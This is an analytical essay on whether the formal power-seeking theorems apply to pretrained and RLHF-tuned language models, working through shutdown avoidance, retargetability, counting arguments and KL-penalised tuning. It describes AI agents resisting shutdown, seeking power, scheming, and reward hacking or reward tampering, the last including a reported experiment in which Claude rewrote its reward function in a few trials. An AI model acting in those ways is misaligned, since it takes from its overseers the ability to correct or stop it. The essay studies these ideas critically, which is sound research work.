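# Do power-seeking theorems apply to language models?

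## What the theorems of 2019 to 2022 prove and assume

The power-seeking theorems are a small family of mathematical results showing, roughly, that for most goals an artificial agent could have, the best plan keeps the agent running and keeps its options open. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, proved the best known of them with several co-authors between 2019 and 2022, and they have become a standard formal reference for the worry that advanced AI might resist shutdown. The theorems describe idealised decision-makers, whereas a language model is trained to continue human text and then tuned towards answers that people like. Whether the results carry over to language models is disputed. Turner became a sceptic, and in 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early presentation of the work, calling it "practically irrelevant to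 alignment".

### The terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In Pac-Man, the state is everything on the screen and the actions are the directions the player can move. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy earns the most total reward possible under a given reward function. Usually, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t before it is added to the total, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1. When γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards from the next move.

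Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Stuart Russell's illustration of it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal from the claim that agents will actually pursue those things. The first claim doesn't establish the second, since few people rob banks even though money would help most people with most of their plans.

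Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes the model towards answers that people rate highly. Text generation can be described as an MDP in which each action is a token, though the theorems were developed with game-playing agents and robots in mind.

### The 2021 theorem

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists four papers with power-seeking theorems, the earliest by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2016. Their model included resources, which an agent moved between regions of a universe, taking them from the regions it did not care about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues assumed only states, actions and rewards, and asked whether anything like a drive for power would follow from the structure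 of the environment. The result is usually dated to 2021, when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

In a finite MDP with an unspecified reward function, each policy followed from a state s produces a record of how often the agent visits every state, with later visits discounted. These records are the agent's options at s. The agent has exactly one option at a terminal state, because it stays there forever whatever it does.

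Power, on the definition that Turner and colleagues adopt, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. So they measure how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, V*(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy for R collects starting from s, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. This leaves a sum of future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. The weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by that amount to give an average reward per step.

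Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has POWER 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put forever or move to a neighboring state and stay there has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. With three states to choose from, all one step away, POWER is 3/4.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If all the reward is on the dead end, the dead end has maximal POWER. The paper uses symmetry to state a result that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution. One state's options contain a copy of another's when swapping some state labels in pairs turns every record available from the second state into a record available from the first. In the paper's running example, an agent stands at a fork. On the left branch, it can stay in one state or alternate between that state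 and a neighbour. On the right branch, it can do either of these or stay in the neighbour. Swapping the labels of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts turns both left-hand options into right-hand options, so the right branch contains a copy of the left branch's options plus one more.

Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. "Most reward functions favour right over left" means that in every orbit, at least as many functions make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The proof pairs functions within an orbit. If left is strictly better under one function, the label swap gives the right-hand states the rewards the left-hand states had. Right is then strictly better, because the agent can earn on the right whatever it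 could earn on the left. Different functions remain different after the swap, so each function that favours left has its own counterpart that favours right.

This holds in every orbit, so no starting goal has an orbit in which most goals favor having fewer options. But the count weights every goal in the orbit equally, and the authors warn in a footnote that some may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

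With this machinery they prove that keeping strictly more options open tends to be optimal, and tends to lead to higher POWER, at every discount rate. This result requires the copy relation to hold across whole trajectories, a condition they call hard to satisfy. Their main theorem needs less symmetry and covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the states they end up cycling through matter. Under most reward functions, they head towards larger collections of such cycles.

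Shutdown enters as a special case. Model it as a terminal state: a single end point with no way out. If the agent can reach other end points, most reward functions make it optimal to finish at one of those, and since nothing leads out of shutdown, finishing elsewhere means never entering it. (A robot may still pause in the middle of a room. It can leave that spot again.)

Optimal policies can favor states with less POWER, so the link between the two is not true by definition. The paper's appendix has a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, the action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. The higher-POWER state keeps more end points within reach, but going there is a detour for most reward functions.

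People do not appear in the theorem either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they concede that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources comes "without extended argument". Thorstad further objects that an agent could want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. The proved result is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and the claims about hoarding resources and disempowering people are extrapolations from it.

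### Pac-Man with three outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shrink the argument to a size that a reader can check by hand. Pac-Man has three possible outcomes. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and finishes with either a cherry or an apple. A goal is an assignment of utilities to the three outcomes. With the values 10, 5 and 0 there are six assignments, and they form a single orbit:

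| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Does Pac-Man avoid death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | No |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | No |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Yes |

Pac-Man avoids death in four of the six rows. In the other two, the ghost has the highest utility. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's in either of those two rows gives a row in which Pac-Man survives, and the four possible swaps produce each survival row exactly once. The same holds for any three distinct numbers in place of 10, 5 and 0.

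The two-to-one ratio depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we count the cherry and the apple as a single outcome, "alive", there are only two assignments, one for each side. The full game has thousands of end points beyond the ghost, and the ratio grows with their number.

### From optimality to retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the 2021 argument needs something weaker than an optimal agent, although the proof appears to rely on optimality. No real learned system is optimal in a sizable environment. The argument depends on the swaps in the table, where changing the utilities changes where Pac-Man goes.

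They call this property retargetability. Let A be a small set of outcomes (the ghost) and B a larger one (the fruit). A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and returns a probability of choosing from each set. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation works as a switch: whenever θ makes A more likely than B, the permuted θ makes B more likely than A. A stronger version asks for n permutations that meet three conditions:

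- Each permutation flips the choice from A to B.
- Each permuted parameter is still one of the parameters under consideration.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. If k members of an orbit favour A, applying the n permutations to each of them gives n × k results. These all favour B by the first condition, belong to the orbit as restricted to admissible parameters by the second, and are distinct by the third. So at least n × k members favour B, and at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B or is indifferent. In Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the four surviving rows.

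The tendency holds for a wide range of decision procedures. An agent that minimises utility also survives in four of the six cases, though not the same four. An agent that chooses at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility, survives with probability at least 0.993 in four cases and about 0.007 in the other two. A "satisficer", which picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, always survives in two cases and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one.

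Unlike the utility maximiser, a procedure they call "stubborn" picks the ghost whatever θ is. Permuting the utilities never changes its choice, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not cover it. A procedure that chooses uniformly among the three outcomes also ignores θ, but it counts as retargetable in a trivial sense because it already favours the larger set two to one. (Choosing a random final outcome is different from pressing random buttons, which in Pac-Man would probably get the player killed early.) The stubborn procedure therefore falls outside the theorem because it always chooses from the smaller set, not merely because it ignores θ.

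The same definition can apply to a whole training process, with the reward function as the parameter and the trained policy's behaviour as the outcome. Turner and Tadepalli try this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to find. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards for items cannot retarget it towards other rooms. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword carries a larger reward than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because much of a training algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to apply it to different tasks.

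Krakovna and Kramar, two researchers at DeepMind, tried to extend the result to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They grant that the earlier theorems do not settle how a trained agent will behave, because the agent may optimise something other than its training reward, and because training shapes its goals, so they are not drawn at random from all possible rewards. They consider all the reward functions compatible with training, meaning those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and then put the agent in a new situation from which it can reach none of the states it saw in training. Training does not constrain the rewards there, so one can permute them freely. If γ is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely turns a goal that favoured shutdown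 into one that favours avoiding it. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. The argument needs further assumptions, including that the agent has learned a goal and that this goal is a uniformly random pick from the compatible ones.

### Four assumptions to check

To apply the theorems to an actual system, one has to believe four things about it.

1. The environment has more outcomes behind survival than behind shutdown. Formally, the larger set must contain copies of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can spoil the exact match, and they left "almost similar" cases open.

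2. The system's goals are defined over those outcomes. Retargetability over something else can point the other way. Suppose that at the start of Montezuma's Revenge only one of five actions keeps the player alive. A procedure that one can retarget across the five actions, with no regard to what follows, will tend to pick one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying, and also less useful.

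3. The system is optimal, or at least retargetable. The 2021 theorem covers only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and Turner and colleagues explicitly left the step to learned policies to future work. The 2022 theorem relaxes optimality but does not establish that any particular training process is retargetable. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) keeps the condition in view: the prediction holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

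4. Counting permutations is informative about which goal a real system has. Four rows in six is a fact about a table, and it becomes a probability only if each row is equally likely. Developers do not draw reward functions from a hat. Thorstad calls the omission "designer neutrality" and argues that what one wants to know is what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Turner and colleagues had anticipated the point, replying that even a designer who is trying may find it hard to specify a reward function that does not reward bad power-seeking. That may well be so, but it is a claim about designers and training, and the theorems do not prove it.

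## Why Turner came to doubt that his theorems matter, 2022 to 2024

In an early online exchange about the theorems, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. This was the first time Turner had met the objection, and he argued against it, but it later changed his mind. Ngo's example was that a human whose neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproductive fitness would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do.

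Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He admitted in a footnote that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious tasks. He also thought it was right to start with optimal behaviour because it was the easier case, and then add the differences that matter. On shutdown, he argued that if people can see that most goals are better served by staying on, a highly capable agent can see it too, even if it isn't optimal.

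Ngo thought this was the wrong kind of simplification. He said that an optimal policy for a table of states is a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. His other point, which has held up even better, was that an agent would seek power in pursuit of the goals it had learned, and those may be quite unlike the reward functions used in training. Perhaps neural networks readily learn to follow rules and only rarely learn to plan. Turner agreed that the biases of the training process should be considered, but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

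In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between left and right in which the right is worth more to an optimal agent but less to one that learns by trial and error. The left leads to two end points, both easy to reach. The right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), and every other action leads to the third. If rewards are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect 3/4 on the right (the best of three draws) and 2/3 on the left (the best of two). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only 1/2 on the right (a single draw). The appendix defines a version of POWER for the policies an agent can actually find, but the main theorems use the ordinary version.

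Turner eventually added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error".

### Reward as reinforcement

In June 2022, Turner still wrote in the abstract of his doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022) that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. Later that year, in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that many people, himself included, had misunderstood what reward does in reinforcement learning.

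The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes the ones most associated with RLHF. The policy is a neural network with weights θ, which gives each action a probability. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) sets out, one defines J(θ) as the expected discounted reward under that policy and computes the direction in which to change θ so that J rises. In the simplest version, the agent acts for a while and the training program then updates the weights:

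θ ← θ + α × Σ_t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the action the agent took in state s_t, G_t is the discounted reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient term, ∇ log π_θ, is the direction in weight space that makes that action more likely. Reward only sets how far the weights move in that direction.

Take a robot with a single weight that is equally likely to pick up a piece of trash or ignore it. It happens to pick it up. With a step size of 0.1 and a logistic function turning the weight into a probability, a reward of 10 raises the chance of picking up trash next time from 50% to about 62%. A reward of 2 raises it to about 52%, and a reward of 0 leaves it alone. The robot never has to observe the number, predict it or have any concept of it. (PPO, a popular refinement, multiplies by how much better the action turned out than expected, but the principle is similar.)

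Turner distinguishes an agent that gets a lot of reward from a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose getting reward over doing the task if it could only do one. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the bin. The training update strengthens whatever computation led to the act, such as recognising trash and reaching for it, so it can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had none.

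Turner argues that training selects for agents that get high reward, but selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness.

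I think the argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it is easy to overextend. The formula is also a gradient ascent step on expected reward, so training does push towards higher reward. This leaves open what goals the resulting network will have, and reward could be one of them.

This matters for the theorems because the 2021 proof treats the reward function as the agent's goal, so permuting the rewards permutes the goal. If reward is only reinforcement, permuting it changes the course of training, and someone still has to work out how that affects the learned goals. This does not undermine instrumental convergence, which Turner relies on in the essay. He argues that an agent that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to press its own reward button, because pressing it would make the agent care less about trash.

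### Planners and brains

Some systems do search for reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a tree search through possible continuations. Critics of the essay pointed out that with enough search, the tree reaches the actual ends of games, where the true reward corrects any errors in the network's estimates. Turner answered that in practice the program relies on learned estimates, which may track something that was only correlated with winning. He would agree that reward was the target if the program chose its moves mainly by searching on the reward signal directly. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan through a model of the environment.

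Human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement, and many people care about something close to their own reward signal. Turner called this the strongest evidence against his view. He guessed that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He still expected reward to be a secondary motive in most learners, as he thinks it is in most people. That guess is based on one species whose learning algorithm we only partly understand, and it may or may not hold for machines.

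Another critic argued that if a design would be dangerous when learning works perfectly, we should not expect errors in learning to make it safe yet leave it capable. That is a reasonable worry about safety, but it does not make the theorems useful as predictions, since they do not describe what imperfect learning produces.

### Turner's caveats, in order

Turner and colleagues revised the 2021 paper in January 2023. The original abstract described agents seeking power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". They changed this phrase to "their objectives", which drops the suggestion that an agent's goal is whatever its designers wrote down. They still predicted that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and still expected the key conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies.

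Turner was blunter in his next caveat, dated 16 May 2023, which called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* "practically irrelevant". He granted that the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but complained of its "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do and told readers to absorb the 2022 essay first. A similar note on a companion post adds that reward functions are not goals and that real-world policies are not optimal.

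Turner was less critical of the 2022 paper on retargetability. In the May note, he credited it with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward functions more realistically. When he announced the paper, he said it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, and that it was informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as diamonds or paperclips. His milder judgment seems fair to me, since the 2022 theorem doesn't assume that a trained agent wants its training reward.

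By 2024, Turner was making the same criticism of both papers. In a memo written for a retreat, he said he had spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken picture of agents as reward maximisers. In a footnote, he names both papers and jokingly calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". His objection is that one can't count the functions with some property and conclude that training will probably produce one of them. This is a criticism of the papers as forecasts of training, and he doesn't dispute the proofs.

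### What he still believed

In the note conceding Ngo's point, Turner says the theorems still give interesting results about utility functions inside a planning system, defined over the system's own model of the world. Such a planner chooses actions by comparing predicted outcomes, so changing the values it assigns to outcomes redirects it. Whether a given network contains such a planner is a separate question.

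Turner also limits the memo's optimism to networks scaled up with pretraining and light RLHF. He argues that these are unlikely to become schemers, AIs that feign good behaviour while pursuing their own ends, and he explicitly sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning on rich tasks, he called it potentially a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency." Another reader accepted the main argument but put the chance of a schemer at more like 5% than 0.1%, and doubted that the leading models at the time had received only light tuning.

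Turner has also offered a different argument for expecting power-seeking, one that doesn't rely on counting. He argues that people will configure AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce actions that gain power. He sees a decent chance that some systems will come to seek power for its own sake. A critic objected that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary instrumental behaviour, since a good agent keeps some resources in reserve against surprises. Turner replied that he means a desire for power that doesn't serve a further plan. The argument is informal and each step could fail, but it at least starts from how training works.

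In 2025 Turner returned to the subject of reward. Language models had by then become notorious for "reward hacking", for example by hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. Turner classed this as specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and distinguished it from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment that nudged the company's model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result is evidence against tampering, but it is little evidence of whether a model picks its actions because they will score well. Turner acknowledged that nobody knows how to test that reliably.

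He also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had assumed that a learner in early training would have no concept of reward, and therefore no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard training.

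Other researchers still use the theorems, sometimes repeating his warning. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, cites the 2021 result as proof about optimal policies and notes Turner's caution against applying such results to trained policies.

### What counting can tell us

Suppose we grant that a system has goals over outcomes. Does it help to know that most permutations of those goals favour survival?

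In his memo, Turner attacks a similar inference about schemers, which says that because many different goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour and relatively few are benign, training will probably find a schemer. His counterexample, which he took from other critics of the argument, is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign one of those sums to each pair. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, but one picked at random from these would answer a new problem correctly only about once in 20,000 tries. The trained network nevertheless generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

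So what is true of the vast majority of functions that fit the training data can fail to predict what training finds. This is a strong argument against naive counting, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce harmless goals. In the addition example, one simple rule fits the data and most of the alternatives are complicated. But two goals that produce the same behaviour throughout training and differ only over shutdown might be equally simple, so a bias towards simplicity wouldn't favour either.

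Defenders of counting can argue for counting settings of the network's weights instead of functions, and Turner agrees that this would be much better. Some evidence suggests that the share of weight space implementing a function approximates the chance that training finds it. But nobody knows how to estimate those shares for scheming, let alone for the goals in the theorems.

In 2021 Turner had tried a weighted count, in which goals are more probable the shorter the computer program that specifies them. A program for a goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one for a goal that favours survival by appending an instruction that swaps the rewards of the relevant states. The new program is longer only by the length of that instruction. If the instruction takes k bits, the survival-favouring goals together have at least about 2^−k times the probability of the shutdown-favouring ones. For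 k = 20 that factor is about one in a million. Turner thought the true figure was far higher, because there are many possible swaps and many other ways to specify such goals. But the proof gives only the lower bound, and a preference for short programs is at best a rough approximation of the biases of neural-network training.

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the objection with a different example. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and each state is some harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of all the options available outside. The 2021 theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

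If we accept that conclusion, we could easily remove the danger by building agents a Dreamland. We could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but that reply depends on what the agent cares about rather than on the number of states. I find it more plausible than accepting the conclusion, and it does not entirely defeat the theorems. A defender can count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about, and there may well be more of those in the outside world than in a switched-off computer. But this requires knowledge of the agent's goals, which the symmetry argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Turner had conceded a similar point to Ngo, that if goals can range over entire histories of the universe, any behaviour maximises some goal.

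Thorstad's other challenge is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so the permuted values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would favour robbery, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have the swapped values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, at −150 and −500, helping comes out best in only 6 of the 24 permutations, but he is no more likely to turn criminal than before.

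This shows that the size of an orbit can't by itself tell us the odds, but not that the odds are low for AI. Thorstad's confidence about himself rests on what we know of human upbringing. For machines, he has to add the premise that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training would still learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models can understand such moral judgments, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model understands what people want, and weaker evidence about what it would do if it had the power to act.

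## Pretrained and RLHF-tuned models checked against the assumptions

People often conflate two objections to applying the theorems to language models. It is wrong to object that theorems about Markov decision processes can't apply to a language model because it isn't in one, and a few lines are enough to show why. A much better objection is that neither pretraining nor light RLHF selected the model for its effects on the world. This holds for pretraining, and for RLHF up to a point that can be calculated.

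### Text generation as an MDP

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define a token-level MDP. The state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text. A special end token finishes the reply, and no reward comes after it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives nearly the same description, with no discounting and a single reward when the model produces the end token. The next state depends only on the current text and the chosen token, so the process meets the definition of an MDP, and a length limit makes it finite.

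The form of the reward doesn't prevent the theorems from applying either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists as a limitation that the theorems assume an agent that maximises, or is trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards for individual time steps. A single score for the finished text is such a sum, with every term but one equal to zero.

Now shrink the model until its options fit on a page. It has two ordinary tokens, *a* and *b*, and an end token, and it can write at most two ordinary tokens before it has to stop. Seven finished strings are possible, counting the empty one. Give each string its own end state and assign seven different rewards to them. (The usual description sends all finished texts to one absorbing state, but Turner's rewards attach to states, so the strings need separate ones.)

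| First token | Strings it can lead to | Share of reward orderings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| End | the empty string | 1/7 |
| *a* | *a*, *aa*, *ab* | 3/7 |
| *b* | *b*, *ba*, *bb* | 3/7 |

Stopping at once is best only when the empty string has the highest reward, which happens in one in seven orderings. Neither *a* nor *b* has an advantage over the other, because swapping the two letters turns the strings that start with *a* into the strings that start with *b*.

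So the theorem holds here, and it predicts longer text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, only about one possible string in 50,000 is shorter than the limit. For nearly every reward ordering, then, the best reply runs to full length and is almost certainly gibberish, since almost all strings are. Real chatbots stop when they have answered the question, so the rewards their developers use are nothing like a random draw from an orbit.

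Producing the end token does not shut a model down, since the model is still on the server and will answer the next prompt. A plea not to be switched off is one of a vast number of possible replies of the same length, and counting those replies gives it no extra weight. In a similar example, Dreamland, from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a large number of harmless states was enough to change what most reward functions favoured.

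Turner had made much the same point about text environments while revising the 2021 paper. A critic had proposed a chatbot that talks to a customer in a conversation that never ends, with the text so far as the state. Every state then leads to the same number of new states. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER, and Turner concluded that optimal policies in this environment have no particular tendencies.

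The critic replied that some string might hack the customer, take over computers around the world and secure the payments that the chatbot was rewarded for. Turner answered that one reward function might favour such a string, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. In this model, events in the world don't affect what the agent can type next, so it has nothing to gain by controlling the world. He added that we can't infer anything from this about the risks from learned systems. If the model of the environment includes ways people can interfere with the agent or turn it off, differences in POWER return.

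The critic then made a better argument, which starts with any environment where the theorems predict power-seeking and adds a log of every action the agent has taken. No state can now occur twice, so the environment branches like a tree and the tendency to seek power disappears. This seems absurd, because the log affects nothing else.

Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for most goals defined over both the world and the log. Most of these goals depend on the log, and a goal that depends on the log can reward any sequence of actions. Goals that depend only on the rest of the world still favour survival. He also pointed out that the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed, which no security camera could do. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people would want to give an agent are structured.

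This exchange seems to show that an MDP description alone can't establish whether a chatbot tends to seek power. The same chatbot has no such tendency if its goals are about strings, but may well have one if its goals are about the effects of those strings. The states and actions don't determine which kind of goal it has, or whether it has goals at all, so we have to look at its training to find out.

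### What pretraining selects for

Pretraining minimises a prediction loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The x's are the tokens of an existing document, θ is the network's weights, and p_θ is the probability the network assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The loss is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the correct token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

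During pretraining, each next token the model receives comes from the document, whatever the model predicted. Its predictions therefore have no consequences within training, so the loss cannot favour a prediction for its effects.

Putting nearly all the probability on the most likely token doesn't minimise the loss, either. Suppose *a* follows a certain passage 60% of the time and *b* follows it 40% of the time. Predicting exactly 60% and 40% gives an average loss of 0.67, while putting 99% on *a* gives 1.85. An optimal policy rewarded for guessing the token would always guess *a*, whereas an optimal predictor gives each token the same probability it has in the data.

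Since 2022, many AI safety researchers have described a pretrained language model as a simulator of text. On this view, the network is something like a law of physics. It continues a scene but has no preference about how the scene turns out. The scene may contain a character with goals and plans, such as a smuggler working out whom to bribe. But the network will just as readily continue a story about the customs officer, and it may have the smuggler caught because such stories often end that way. The character can also disappear when the scene changes, without any loss to the network.

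The model could instead be seen as an agent whose single goal is to predict text well. Such an agent would have a reason to write dull, predictable text and to avoid being switched off before it could predict more. People who hold the simulator view answer that training gives no reason to expect such an agent, since the network never had the chance to make its own task easier. This argument is about what training rewards, so it can't rule out that some networks develop such a goal by accident.

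Critics of the simulator view object that predicting is not the same as imitating. To predict the result reported in a scientific paper, a network needs information that the writer got only by running the experiment. Training can therefore push the network beyond the abilities of anyone whose text it was trained on, perhaps through internal mechanisms that nobody understands. This objection gives good reason not to assume that a predictor must be weak or simple, but it doesn't show that training selects the network for its effects on the world.

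The theorem can, however, apply to the characters that the network writes. Suppose a prompt describes the three-outcome Pac-Man game, gives each outcome a value and asks for the best move. A competent model will answer correctly whichever values the prompt assigns. The model is retargetable here, with the prompt as the parameter, so the theorem applies to the player that the prompt creates. The step from counting prompts to forecasting behaviour remains doubtful, because people choose prompts for their own reasons, not at random. The simulator view thus moves the question of power-seeking from the network to its characters, which would matter a good deal if a character's words could trigger actions through tools.

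### How far RLHF moves the model

RLHF samples text from the model and rewards some of it, so the model's outputs do have consequences in training, though narrow ones. People compare replies, a second network learns to score replies as those people would, and training adjusts the model to raise the score. In the simplest description, which Rafailov and colleagues contrast with the token-level one, the whole reply is a single action that receives a single reward. There is no later reward that the model could obtain by avoiding shutdown.

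Developers also add a penalty for straying from the reference model, the model RLHF starts from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. It would do so even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

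The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy is:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is its reward, π0 is the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales by Z(x). When β is large, the factors are all close to 1 and the probabilities change little. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the collapsed one.

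This has the form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They note that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while some methods that only reduce divergence from a target distribution, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. The optimum is the same under either description, though theirs may be more useful. Calling the optimum a posterior doesn't make resistance to shutdown any less likely, because that likelihood depends on the reference model's probabilities, the rewards and the strength of the penalty.

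Here is an example with invented numbers, meant as an illustration and not as a measurement of any model. Asked to shut down, the reference model accepts with probability 0.98 and resists in two different ways with probability 0.01 each. One of the three options gets a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. The formula then gives the following chances of acceptance:

| Rewarded option | Acceptance at β = 1 | Acceptance at β = 0.1 |
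|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| First way of resisting | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| Second way of resisting | 96.3% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the model accepts shutdown more than 96% of the time, whichever outcome is rewarded. No permutation of the reward makes resistance more likely than acceptance, so the system is not retargetable from acceptance to resistance. Turner and Tadepalli list this as a case their results don't cover. At β = 0.1, rewarding one form of resistance makes that form about 99.6% likely, so two of the three possible rewards lead to resistance, as the theorem requires. The system becomes retargetable when β falls below about 0.22.

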